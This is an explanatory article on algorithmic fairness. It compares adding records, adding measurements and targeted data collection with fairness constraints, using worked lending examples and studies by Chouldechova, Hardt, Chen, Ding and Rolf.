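# What makes algorithmic decisions fairer: more data, better-chosen data or fairness constraints

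## The question and how fairness is measured

Algorithmic fairness research studies computer models that score people, especially what to do when a model works worse for one group than for another. Banks use these models to choose borrowers, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to select claims for inspection. A *decision system* is any model whose predictions about people determine what happens to them or help staff decide.

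A lender, for example, may want to know which applicants will repay a loan. Its *training data* are records of past borrowers. Each record holds facts about the person, such as income, years in the job and earlier debts, and a *label*, the outcome the lender later recorded (repaid or defaulted). A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect the facts with the labels and produces a *model*. The model uses a new applicant's facts to compute a *score*, here an estimate of the probability of repayment. The lender sets a *threshold* and approves applicants who score above it.

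Suppose an audit finds that the lender turns away reliable borrowers from one group much more often than reliable borrowers from another. The lender could buy more records like the ones it has. It could look for records of borrowers from the group its files mostly lack, or from towns where it recently opened branches. It could learn more about the borrowers already in its files, such as whether they pay their rent on time. It could recheck the labels, which may be wrong more often for one group than for the other. Or it could leave the data alone and impose a *fairness constraint*, a rule that limits the difference between the groups, either during training or on the finished model's outputs. All of these cost money, and the wrong choice may enlarge the lender's database without reducing its errors.

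Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) argue in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* that information with specific characteristics matters more than additional training data. They name deliberately chosen fairness constraints, data that fill a model's *blind spots* (kinds of cases on which it fails unnoticed because the data contain few or no examples), variety in the data, and a fit between the data and the environment in which the system will work. Such information is supposed to reduce what they call entropy, or more plainly *misalignment*, which is the gap between what a decision system does and what it was meant to do, above all unequal errors or outcomes between groups.

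The claim is plausible, but its support is weaker than the size of the review suggests. Dolata and colleagues, writing in the *Information Systems Journal*, based it on a survey of 310 articles (their appendix counts 280, from 2017 to 2020). They ran no experiment comparing kinds of information, and they left open which kinds help, which is what the lender most needs to know. *Deletion-Robust Submodular Maximization at Scale* (Kazemi, Zadimoghaddam and Karbasi, 2017), which they cite on the data side, offers algorithms for picking a small, representative subset of a large dataset that stays useful after someone deletes part of the data for privacy or fairness reasons. That is a different problem from whether targeted data beat more data. The claim also uses "information" broadly, to cover both collected records and written rules.

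### The measures, on one table

Any test of the claim needs a measure of fairness, and there are several. The table below describes an invented lender with 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its model produces only two scores, 0.9 and 0.4, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9. (A real lender never learns what the applicants it declined would have done. Here we suppose that it does.)

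| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays (true positive) | 72 | 36 |
| Approved, defaults (false positive) | 8 | 4 |
| Declined, would have repaid (false negative) | 8 | 24 |
| Declined, would have defaulted (true negative) | 12 | 36 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive. Here, that is the share who repay or would have repaid, which is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

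*Demographic parity* requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. The lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the *group gap*, the difference between the two groups in the chosen measure, is 40 percentage points. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised two objections to this measure. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally where training data on the second group are scarce. Second, the measure rules out a perfect model, because a lender that foresaw every repayment would approve 80 people in group A and 60 in group B.

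Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that a perfect model always passes. *Equal opportunity* requires that, among people whose true outcome is positive, the system correctly identify the same share in each group. The lender approves 72 of the 80 reliable borrowers in group A, a true positive rate of 90%, and 36 of the 60 in group B, a rate of 60%. *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates. The lender approves 8 of the 20 people in group A who default (40%) and 4 of the 40 in group B (10%), so it fails both conditions of equalized odds.

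A score is *calibrated* if, among the people who receive a score of p, a share p turn out positive. One can require this within each group separately. The lender's scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. Among applicants who score 0.9, 72 of 80 repay in group A and 36 of 40 in group B, which is 90% in each group. Among those who score 0.4, 8 of 20 repay in group A and 24 of 60 in group B, which is 40% in each.

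The last measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group for which it is least accurate. The lender is right about 84 people in group A and 72 in group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 72%. The overall accuracy of 78% hides the lower accuracy for group B. Unlike the other measures, worst-group accuracy is a level of performance rather than a difference between groups, which becomes important below.

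### Why one model cannot pass every test

The lender's mixed results do not come from carelessness. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down the equation that ties the quantities together. Let p now stand for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR for the share of reliable borrowers whom the lender declines, and FPR for the false positive rate. Then

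FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This formula follows from dividing the number of approved defaulters by the number of approved repayers. It gives 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B, as in the table.

Suppose the lender finds a way to approve 90% of reliable borrowers in group B too, while 90% of the applicants it approves still repay. Equal opportunity then holds, but equalized odds fails because group B's false positive rate is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 15%, against 40% in group A. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives the general result that equal opportunity and equal predictive value can both hold when base rates differ, but false positive rates will then be unequal. If the lender also raises group B's false positive rate to 40%, it approves 54 people in that group who repay and 16 who default. An approved applicant then has a 77% chance of repaying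 in group B and a 90% chance in group A.

Chouldechova was addressing a current dispute over COMPAS, a tool that courts in the United States used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. (A "positive" here is bad for the person concerned, unlike in the loan case.) In the data from Broward County, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%. With these figures, the equation gives similar predictive values, roughly 62% and 59%. The tool's critics and defenders were both reading the data correctly, but the critics looked at error rates and the defenders at how often high-risk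 ratings proved correct.

When a score has only two possible values, calibration within groups guarantees equal predictive values across groups. This need not hold for scores with more values, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold. A longer version of Chouldechova's paper from 2017 therefore treats the two properties separately. It finds that COMPAS is roughly calibrated, but that its predictive values are equal across groups only when the cutoff for "high risk" is 4 or higher on its ten-point scale.

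Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) avoid the complication in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* by working with the scores themselves. Instead of equal error rates, they require that people whose true outcome is positive have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people whose true outcome is negative. The invented lender also fails both of these conditions, because reliable borrowers average 0.85 in group A and 0.70 in group B, while defaulters average 0.60 and 0.45. They proved that these two conditions and calibration within groups can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

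In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, p. So if x is the average score of the positives and y that of the negatives, p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). For group A this gives 0.60 = 0.15 × 4, and for group B 0.45 = 0.30 × 1.5. If the groups had the same x and the same y, the equation would have to hold with both 4 and 1.5, which is possible only when x is 1 and y is 0, i.e., when every score is right. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, even if a loan officer writes down probabilities by hand.

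*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. If both groups have true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the approval rate in each is f + p(t − f), where p is the share of the group that would repay. When p differs between the groups, their approval rates match only if t equals f, which means the lender approves future defaulters at the same rate as future repayers.

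Better information can therefore ease some of these conflicts but not others. As predictions become more accurate, calibration and equal error rates become more compatible. Accuracy does not bring demographic parity closer in the same way, because a perfect model reproduces any difference in base rates in the labels. Any claim that a decision is fairer has to name the measure used, because a dataset that improves one measure may leave another unchanged or make it worse.

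A case study by Hardt and colleagues shows how much the choice of fairness measure matters. They took 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and worked out whom a profit-seeking lender would approve under different rules, assuming that a loan pays off when the chance of avoiding default is at least 82%. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%, and under demographic parity the disadvantage among non-defaulters reversed. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the scores predicted default best for white applicants, and the rule requires a lender to classify everyone "as poorly as the hardest group". Under equalized odds, non-defaulters in every group also found it slightly harder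 to get a loan.

### Closing a gap and helping a group

That last result shows a problem with measuring progress by the gap alone. The hypothetical lender could remove its gap in true positive rates by randomly refusing one in three of group A's high scorers. Group A's rate would fall from 90% to 60%, and 24 reliable borrowers would lose their loans, but nobody in group B would benefit.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this *levelling down* in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Their main example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its builders can first reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, starting with those whose predictions are least certain. This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, a trade most people would accept. At some point, further changes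 of this kind would lower accuracy too much, and a gap remains. The builders can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but this detects no additional cancers.

Few people would knowingly lower one group's results to make groups equal, but software does it routinely. A rule of equality does not specify the level at which the groups should be equal. For example, approving everybody and approving nobody both satisfy demographic parity. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the rule. Changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain such cases, so the most accurate way to reach equality raises one group's results and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, with slightly more flexible models and tested three constraints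 separately. Each time, the lower group's results rose and the higher group's fell. A method from IBM's toolkit had the same effect on German credit data, where women's results rose and men's fell.

These demonstrations do not show how much of the loss was avoidable. A lender with a fixed number of loans cannot approve more people in one group without approving fewer in the other, but Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do not help the worse-off group. They cite a starker case from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most of the fairness methods they tested improved equal opportunity while lowering the average true positive rate of every group. Readers need the rate for each group to notice such a loss, but fairness reports tend to give only the difference between groups.

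A group's error rate can fall without decisions becoming fairer. In bail decisions, the false positive rate is the share of defendants who would not reoffend that the court detains. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that less accurate risk estimates can lower this rate for Black defendants, and that once the rates match across groups, the people detained are "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest. The rate also falls if more people who would not reoffend enter the pool of defendants, because the denominator grows while the number wrongly detained stays the same.

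Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum rate for every group. Suppose the invented lender had to approve at least 80% of reliable borrowers in each group. Group A, at 90%, would need no change, but group B would have to rise from 60%. With its present model, the lender could do this only by approving half of group B's 60 low scorers, and 18 of those 30 people would default. If it had information that distinguished the 24 reliable borrowers among the 60 from the other 36, it could meet the minimum without the extra defaults.

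## What more records and more measurements can fix

Adding records means including more past borrowers, described by the same facts. Adding measurements means collecting new facts about each borrower. These remove different kinds of error, and the gap in error between groups may consist mostly of one kind.

### Three sources of a gap

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. All three are technical terms, and bias here does not mean prejudice. Suppose the lender trained many models, each on a different random sample of past borrowers. For any one applicant, most of the models would make the same prediction. The *optimal prediction* is the best guess anyone could make from the facts on file if they knew exactly how often people with those facts repay.

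*Noise* is the error that remains even with the optimal prediction, because people with identical files behave differently. Only new facts about them can reduce it. *Bias* is the error that arises when most models disagree with the optimal prediction. It usually means the models are too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve, and a more flexible model can reduce it. *Variance* is the error that arises when a model trained on one sample differs from the majority. It tends to be large when the model is flexible and there are few records, and more records reduce it.

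A group's expected error is the sum of the three, so for groups A and B

gap = |(noise A − noise B) + (bias A − bias B) + (variance A − variance B)|.

(When a prediction is simply right or wrong, the terms are weighted, because a model that disagrees with a mistaken majority is right.) The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. If one group has more noise and the other more variance, the gap may be close to zero until the lender buys more records. The extra records reduce the variance, and the gap then reflects the difference in noise.

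Chen and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that when groups have unequal noise, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. This follows because the optimal classifier has no bias or variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and only added bias or variance could offset that difference.

The invented lender of the previous section is such a case, if its scores of 0.9 and 0.4 are the true repayment rates given the facts on file. The best guess is then that everyone who scores 0.9 will repay and everyone who scores 0.4 will default. That guess is wrong for 16 people in group A and 28 in group B. A million more records of the same kind would not change either number. The lender could equalize them by making more wrong guesses in group A. Chen and colleagues think trading accuracy for fairness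 in this way makes sense only when a model is already close to optimal and nobody can measure anything more.

An auditor can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are much harder to estimate when the files contain many facts, because few people have identical files. Comparing two models on the same people is easier, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

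### How error falls as records accumulate

For many kinds of model, error falls along a predictable curve as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues fitted such a *learning curve* to each group separately:

group error = a × n^(−b) + floor

Here n is the number of training records from the group, a sets the size of the error that more records can remove, and b sets how quickly that error declines as n grows. The floor is the noise plus any bias that would remain even with unlimited data.

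For example, a model might have a = 2 and b = 0.5 for both groups, with a floor of 0.10 for the larger group and 0.16 for the smaller. It might start with 9,000 records from the larger group and 1,000 from the smaller.

| Records (larger / smaller group) | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.102 |
| 90,000 / 10,000 | 0.107 | 0.180 | 0.073 |
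| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| 9,000 / 10,000 | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.059 |

Ten times the data in the same proportions removes less than a third of the gap, and no amount removes more than about two fifths. The last row shows the effect of adding 9,000 records from the smaller group alone. That group's error falls to 0.18, the same as when the developer adds 90,000 records in the old proportions. The gap is slightly smaller than with unlimited data in those proportions, but only because the model still makes errors on the larger group that more records would remove.

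With other values, more data widens the gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 records and the group with the lower floor has a = 4 instead of 2. Its error is then 0.226 and the other group's is 0.223, a difference an auditor would barely notice. With 100,000 records each, the errors fall to 0.113 and 0.166, so both groups are better off but the gap has grown to about 0.05.

The example assumes that only a group's own records reduce its error. In practice, one model usually learns from everyone, and patterns in one group's records often hold in the other. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors rose in both groups because each model had less data to learn from. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) concludes from theory that records from either group can help both, although the same imprecision in a shared model may harm one group more than the other.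 In an experiment in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), deleting the disadvantaged group from the training data mostly left the gap in equal opportunity about the same, though the effect was larger in a dataset where that group had supplied nearly half the records. Where patterns carry over between groups this well, the fourth row of the table exaggerates the advantage of targeted collection.

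A large dataset can contain little information relevant to a given person. *Effective sample size* (2023) expresses the precision of a medical prediction as the number of patients just like the person being assessed whose average outcome would give an equally precise estimate. For some individuals, that number was below 30, even though the models were developed on more than 23,000 patients.

### Income, intensive care and book reviews

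Chen and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. The first was Adult, a set of 32,561 American census records from 1994, labelled by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and left gender out of the inputs. The false negative rate (the share of high earners misclassified as low earners) was 0.448 for women and 0.388 for men. The false positive rate was 0.033 for women and 0.111 for men.

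As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the false negative gap fell by 40%. This is the paper's best evidence that more records alone can help, and it suggests that a developer with 1,000 records should look for more before giving up accuracy for fairness. According to the fitted curves, however, little improvement remained. Even with unlimited data, the gap would be about 0.04 for false negatives and 0.08 for false positives. The false positive gap in the full dataset was already 0.078, so more records of the same kind probably would not narrow it.

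To find out where new facts might help, Chen and colleagues looked for groups with an unusually large gap and found one among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. Among high earners in these jobs, the model missed 41.2% of women and 15.7% of men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in all other occupations. One possible reason is that the recorded facts explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing managerial jobs more finely might help, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

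The second dataset held clinical notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. A model read the notes from the first 48 hours and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the sample, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3%. Differences in death rates did not explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but the model's error rates for them were very different. Some of the differences between groups narrowed as the training set grew.

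For cancer patients, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients would not lower them. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. This advice follows from their theory, but they did not have the data to test it.

The third case gave the opposite result. A model predicted reviewers' ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were of books by women. Its mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings) was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Letting the model use more words reduced both errors but left the gap. When Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and added reviews of women's books, the error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.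 They concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

That conclusion rests partly on extrapolated floors of 0.0011 and 0.0013. Floors that low would mean that the words of a review determine its rating almost exactly, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are difficult to estimate, because at realistic sample sizes most of the curve's shape comes from its other term. When they simulated data with known noise, they had difficulty recovering the floor by extending the curve. The observed fall in error between two sample sizes is much firmer evidence than the extrapolated floors.

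### Thirty-two times as many census records

Adult is also an unusual dataset. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reconstructed it from the government survey it came from, with the original incomes. Its $50,000 cutoff was higher than 76% of all incomes in 1994, 88% of Black people's and 89% of women's. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting that all of them earn less than the cutoff. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% accurate for Black people, which reverses the usual pattern. Chen and colleagues had estimated that men's incomes were noisier than women's, and the cutoff probably accounts for much of that difference.

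Ding and colleagues built larger replacements from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. They trained the same type of model on the old data and on the new and compared true positive rates by race.

| Year of data | Records | True positive rate, white | True positive rate, Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 49,531 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 |
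| 2018 | 1,599,229 | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 |

The gap grew even though the newer dataset had 32 times as many records. The extra records may not have caused this, because the two datasets come from different surveys and $50,000 was a much less exceptional income in 2018 than in 1994, which changed the task. Still, the comparison shows that a newer and far larger dataset does not always bring a smaller gap. The model did improve for both groups, finding a larger share of the high earners in each.

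Ding and colleagues attributed the result to a limit on how far better data can reduce errors. In face recognition, the photograph nearly always contains the answer, so errors can approach zero for everyone as the data improve. They cite IBM, which reported a tenfold drop in its system's error for darker-skinned women after retraining on a more diverse set of images. Age, education and occupation do not fully determine a person's income, so some errors will remain however many people answer the survey, and someone has to decide how those errors are divided between groups. Loans, hiring and welfare checks are more like predicting income than recognizing faces.

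In another of their comparisons, where the records came from mattered more than how many there were. A single model trained on the whole country was 81.7% accurate, and it predicted a high income for white people more often than for Black people by 17.7 percentage points. Separate models for each state, each trained on far fewer records, were together 82.8% accurate, with a gap of 16.9 points. The effects of enforcing demographic parity also varied by state. One method reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and close to 5% in others, and another narrowed the gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. A result from one state may not hold in a neighbouring state, however large the sample.

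### Findings from 2025 and 2026

The pattern is much the same for newer kinds of model. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, studied models already trained on a great many tables. Given some labelled records, such a model can predict new cases without further training. Kenfack and colleagues gave one of these models, TabPFN, between 100 and 5,000 records at a time from the census tasks of Ding and colleagues and several other datasets. With more records, accuracy rose substantially, while the gaps between groups rose slightly at first and then stayed level beyond about 700 records.

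A simulation in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) suggests one reason why a gap might rise at first. Models trained on limited data understated the gap that existed in the population, and additional data corrected this only slowly. A model that has learned little gives everyone a score near the average, so scores differ little between groups. A small gap in a model trained on few records may therefore reflect how little the model has learned.

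*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025), an audit of methods for anonymizing personal data, includes a similar test. Its fairness measures stayed relatively stable as the data grew from 10% to 100% of the full set, and the choice of anonymization method affected them more. These experiments all drew larger or smaller samples from existing or simulated data, and none collected data from new people. But they suggest that the 40% fall in Chen and colleagues' first experiment was a favourable case.

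*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also tested the remedy for bias, a larger model, by comparing image classifiers of four sizes, from 18 to 101 layers, on seven datasets. Larger models did not narrow gaps consistently, and the choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) mattered more. A larger model helps only if the smaller one was too simple for one of the groups, which apparently was not the main problem on these datasets.

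### More facts about each person

The invented lender's difficulty was noise among the 60 people in group B who score 0.4. Of these, 24 would repay, but the lender can't tell which. Suppose it finds out who pays their rent on time. Twenty of the 60 do, and 16 of those would repay a loan. Of the other 40, only 8 would. The lender can then replace the score of 0.4 with 0.8 for those who pay their rent on time and 0.2 for the rest.

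If the lender approves everyone who scores 0.8 or more, it is right about 84 people in group B, up from 72 and equal to the number in group A. It approves 52 of group B's 60 reliable borrowers, or 87%, up from 60%. To meet the 80% minimum discussed in the previous section, the lender would have had to accept 18 more defaults. Now it needs to approve only 15 of the 20 punctual tenants, which adds 3 defaults.

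Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) proved a general version of this in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*. They call a new set of scores a *refinement* of an old set if both sets are calibrated and, for each old score, the new scores of the people who had it average to that score. The rent scores qualify, because 20 people at 0.8 and 40 people at 0.2 average 0.4. A refinement separates people who shared an old score and keeps all the information in the old scores.

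At any fixed approval rate, if the lender approves the highest scorers, refining the scores never lowers the true positive rate or the positive predictive value, and never raises the false positive rate. Suppose the lender must approve 70 people in group B. With the old scores, it takes the 40 high scorers and 30 of the rest at random. It then approves 80% of reliable borrowers and 55% of defaulters, and 69% of those it approves repay. With the new scores, it approves 90% of reliable borrowers and 40% of defaulters, and 77% of those it approves repay. The proof treats the refined scores as if they were the true probabilities. Ranking people by true probability is at least as good as any other ranking of the same people, including the one given by the old scores.

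A lender can therefore keep each group's approval rate, and so the gap in approvals, unchanged while more of its loans are repaid. Or it can hold its profit steady and use the improvement to narrow a gap. Garg and colleagues showed this for gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. After a refinement, the best result the lender can reach on any one goal, given its limits on the others, is at least as good as before.

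The theorem requires the scores to be calibrated within each group and the new scores to refine the old ones within each group. New scores that refine the old ones for the population as a whole can still lose everything the old scores revealed about one group. More total information is not enough either. Garg and colleagues describe a predictor that gives three quarters of people a score of 2/3 and the rest a score of 0. By their measure, it contains more information than one that gives two fifths of people a score of 3/4 and the rest 1/3. Yet a lender that requires a 70% chance of repayment can approve two fifths of applicants with the second predictor and nobody with the first.

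The theorem also doesn't imply that a group will receive more loans. A lender that accepts a 40% chance of repayment would have approved all 60 of group B's low scorers. After learning about their rent, it would turn away 40 of them, including 8 who would have repaid. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that better information can lower a minority's approval rate even under demographic parity. A policymaker who wants to prevent this has to set a minimum approval rate explicitly.

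They also give a procedure for combining two sets of scores, such as the lender's own and a credit bureau's. It places people with the same pair of scores in one cell and gives everyone in that cell the repayment rate observed there. The new scores refine both originals, provided each cell holds enough people for a reliable estimate. The rarer the rarest cell is, the more records the procedure needs. Adding facts about people therefore requires more records, and this need is likely to be greatest for small groups.

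A recent result measures how far better prediction can go. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, added up three kinds of unfairness: the difference in average score between the groups' positives, the same difference between their negatives, and miscalibration within groups. Each counts for more where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. For outcomes with two values and scores that are calibrated over the whole population,

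total unfairness = mean squared error × (group A's share of positives − group A's share of negatives).

The lender's mean squared error is 0.15. Group A supplies 80 of the 140 people who repay and 20 of the 60 who default, so the difference in shares is 0.238 and the total is 0.036. The rent records reduce the mean squared error to 0.126 and the total to 0.030, but not every part of the total shrinks. The difference in average score between the two groups' borrowers who repay falls from 0.15 to 0.07, but the difference between their defaulters grows from 0.15 to 0.27 because the lender has become much better at recognizing defaulters in group B.

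Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in real data. They trained four types of model on the COMPAS records and other standard datasets, adding facts step by step and recalibrating the scores. The total fell with the mean squared error almost exactly as the formula predicts, but each of the three parts' share of it kept changing. The formula is an imperfect measure because differences in opposite directions cancel in the sum. It also does not hold for outcomes with many values, such as income in dollars, for which a more accurate model can have a larger total.

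### Asking only about uncertain cases

Facts cost money to collect, and many of them would change no decision. The lender gains little from checking the rent of someone who already scores 0.9. Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed collecting facts one at a time, as a doctor orders tests:

1. Estimate the person's probability from the facts collected so far.
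2. If it lies above an upper limit or below a lower one, stop and decide.
3. Otherwise collect another fact and repeat, until the facts run out or stop making a difference.

A simpler version fixes the number of facts for each group, with more for the group that is harder to predict. Noriega-Campero and colleagues compared both versions with a method that equalizes error rates by randomizing some decisions. In one test, they used data on 70,305 Mexican households to identify the poor ones, as a welfare programme might. Rural households were harder to classify than urban ones. With the same average number of facts per household, the two versions could equalize both error rates and generally made fewer errors than randomization. Adjusting the number for each person tended to work better than setting it by group. Results were similar for German loan applicants and heart patients.

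Randomizing decisions is a low standard to beat, however. The method also needs complete files on everyone in the training data, so someone must first pay to collect every fact about a large sample. The experiments assumed that every fact costs the same. On the Adult data, no setting equalized both error rates for white and non-white people, even when the model could use every recorded fact. A budget that allows fewer facts about the group that is easier to predict can also close a gap by making predictions about that group less accurate.

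A new measurement may add little even when it is relevant. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) gives an example where the disadvantaged group's positives and negatives lie three standard deviations apart on an existing measurement. Adding an independent measurement on which they lie one standard deviation apart raises the combined distance to the square root of 3² + 1², or about 3.16. If positives and negatives are equally common, the lowest possible error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. The money for an extra measurement might do more good elsewhere. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) models this choice with a single budget for screening and benefits, so every extra check leaves less to give out.

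Collecting more data also burdens the people being investigated. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that these methods gather more data on groups already under closer surveillance, and that researchers treat this as a burden to accept for the sake of fairness when it may itself be unfair. Some questions are also more sensitive for some people than for others, such as questions about gender identity for transgender people. If the invented lender checks the rent of everyone who scores 0.4, it investigates 60 of 100 applicants in group B and 20 of 100 in group A. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* suggests that a decision-maker could collect the fact from everyone. That would treat the groups alike, but the lender would have to check 120 more people, all of whom it was already going to approve.

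## Collecting more data from under-represented groups

When Chen and colleagues added reviews of women's books to their training data, the error for women's books fell below the error for men's. Few developers can add records so freely. A lender that can afford only 1,000 records has to divide them between groups, so each record from one group replaces a record from the other. The *allocation* is the share of a training set that comes from each group.

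### The best share for a small group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, worked out which allocation gives the lowest average error. They started from a learning curve like that of Chen and colleagues and added a term for the help that one group's records give another:

group error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own records can reduce. Its size depends on σ², and p sets how quickly it shrinks. The second term is the error that records from any group can reduce, with τ² and q in the same roles. The last term, δ, is the error that remains even with unlimited data.

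If the lender trained a separate model for each group, τ would be zero, because each model would learn only from one group. If group membership made no difference to how people repay, σ would be zero. Many cases lie in between. Suppose a higher income raises the chance of repayment equally in both groups, but people in group B repay slightly more often at every income. The lender can learn the effect of income from either group's records, but needs records from group B to learn how much more often its members repay at a given income.

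For a dataset of fixed size, the split between groups affects only the first term. Let γ be a group's share of the population and α its share of the data. The average error over the population then depends on the sum, over all groups, of γσ²/α^p. At the best split, swapping a record from one group for a record from another no longer lowers this sum, which means that γσ²/α^(p+1) must be the same for every group. The best α is therefore proportional to

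(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

If a minority makes up 10% of the population and has the same σ as the majority, its best share of the data depends on p. If p = 1, the exponent is one half. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, so the minority should supply 0.316/(0.316 + 0.949), or 25% of the data. If p = 0.5, the exponent is two thirds and the best share is about 19%. Both shares exceed 10% because a group with few records gains more from each new one, and the small number of people who benefit only partly offsets this.

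The next table shows the first term of the error for p = 1, σ² = 10 and 1,000 records.

| Minority's share of the data | Error, minority | Error, majority | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 25% | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Raising the minority's share of the data from 10% to 25% cuts its error by 60% and raises the majority's by 20%. A dataset that mirrors the population does not minimize the population's average error. In this example, its average error is no lower than that of an even split, which gives both groups the same error.

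If the minority's σ² were four times the majority's, its best share would rise to 40%. This share does not depend on the dataset's size or on τ, but the formula applies only when p is the same for every group. The formula also minimizes the average error rather than the gap, so a developer who cares mainly about the gap would give the minority a larger share.

### Collecting compared with reweighting

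A developer who can't collect more data can change how much each existing record counts. *Importance weighting* multiplies the influence of each record from an under-represented group. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or worst-group training, adjusts the model to lower the error for whichever group has the highest error. Neither method adds information. If a minority supplies 100 of 1,000 records and each counts nine times, the minority has as much influence as the majority, but any oddity in one of its records also counts nine times. Rolf and colleagues proved that, for almost any choice of weights, sampling the groups in different proportions would estimate the same weighted error with less random variation.

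They compared the approaches on five datasets, each with two groups:

| Data | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Does the subject move by air or land? | Animals, vehicles |
| Skin images | Is the lesion malignant? | Patients 55 and over, under 55 |
| Book reviews | What rating did the reviewer give? | History, fantasy |
| Online courses | Did the student earn a certificate? | At most secondary education, more |
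| Adult census records | Did the person earn over $50,000? | Women, men |

For each dataset, the researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100%. With the photographs, the average error rose steeply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. With the skin images, it rose steeply when older patients made up less than 20%. Over the middle range, the average barely changed, but the error rates of individual groups could change considerably. A developer can therefore often choose a share that reduces errors for the worse-served group without raising the average much.

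On the two image datasets, worst-group training reduced group errors more than importance weighting did. Rolf and colleagues tested only importance weighting on the other three datasets. It made little difference for the course and census data and increased the error for the book reviews. Both methods helped most when one group had very few records and helped less near the best allocation. Rolf and colleagues suggest that the methods help partly by making up for a poor allocation. Worst-group training is still worth trying when more data can't be collected, since it sometimes lowered the average error as well.

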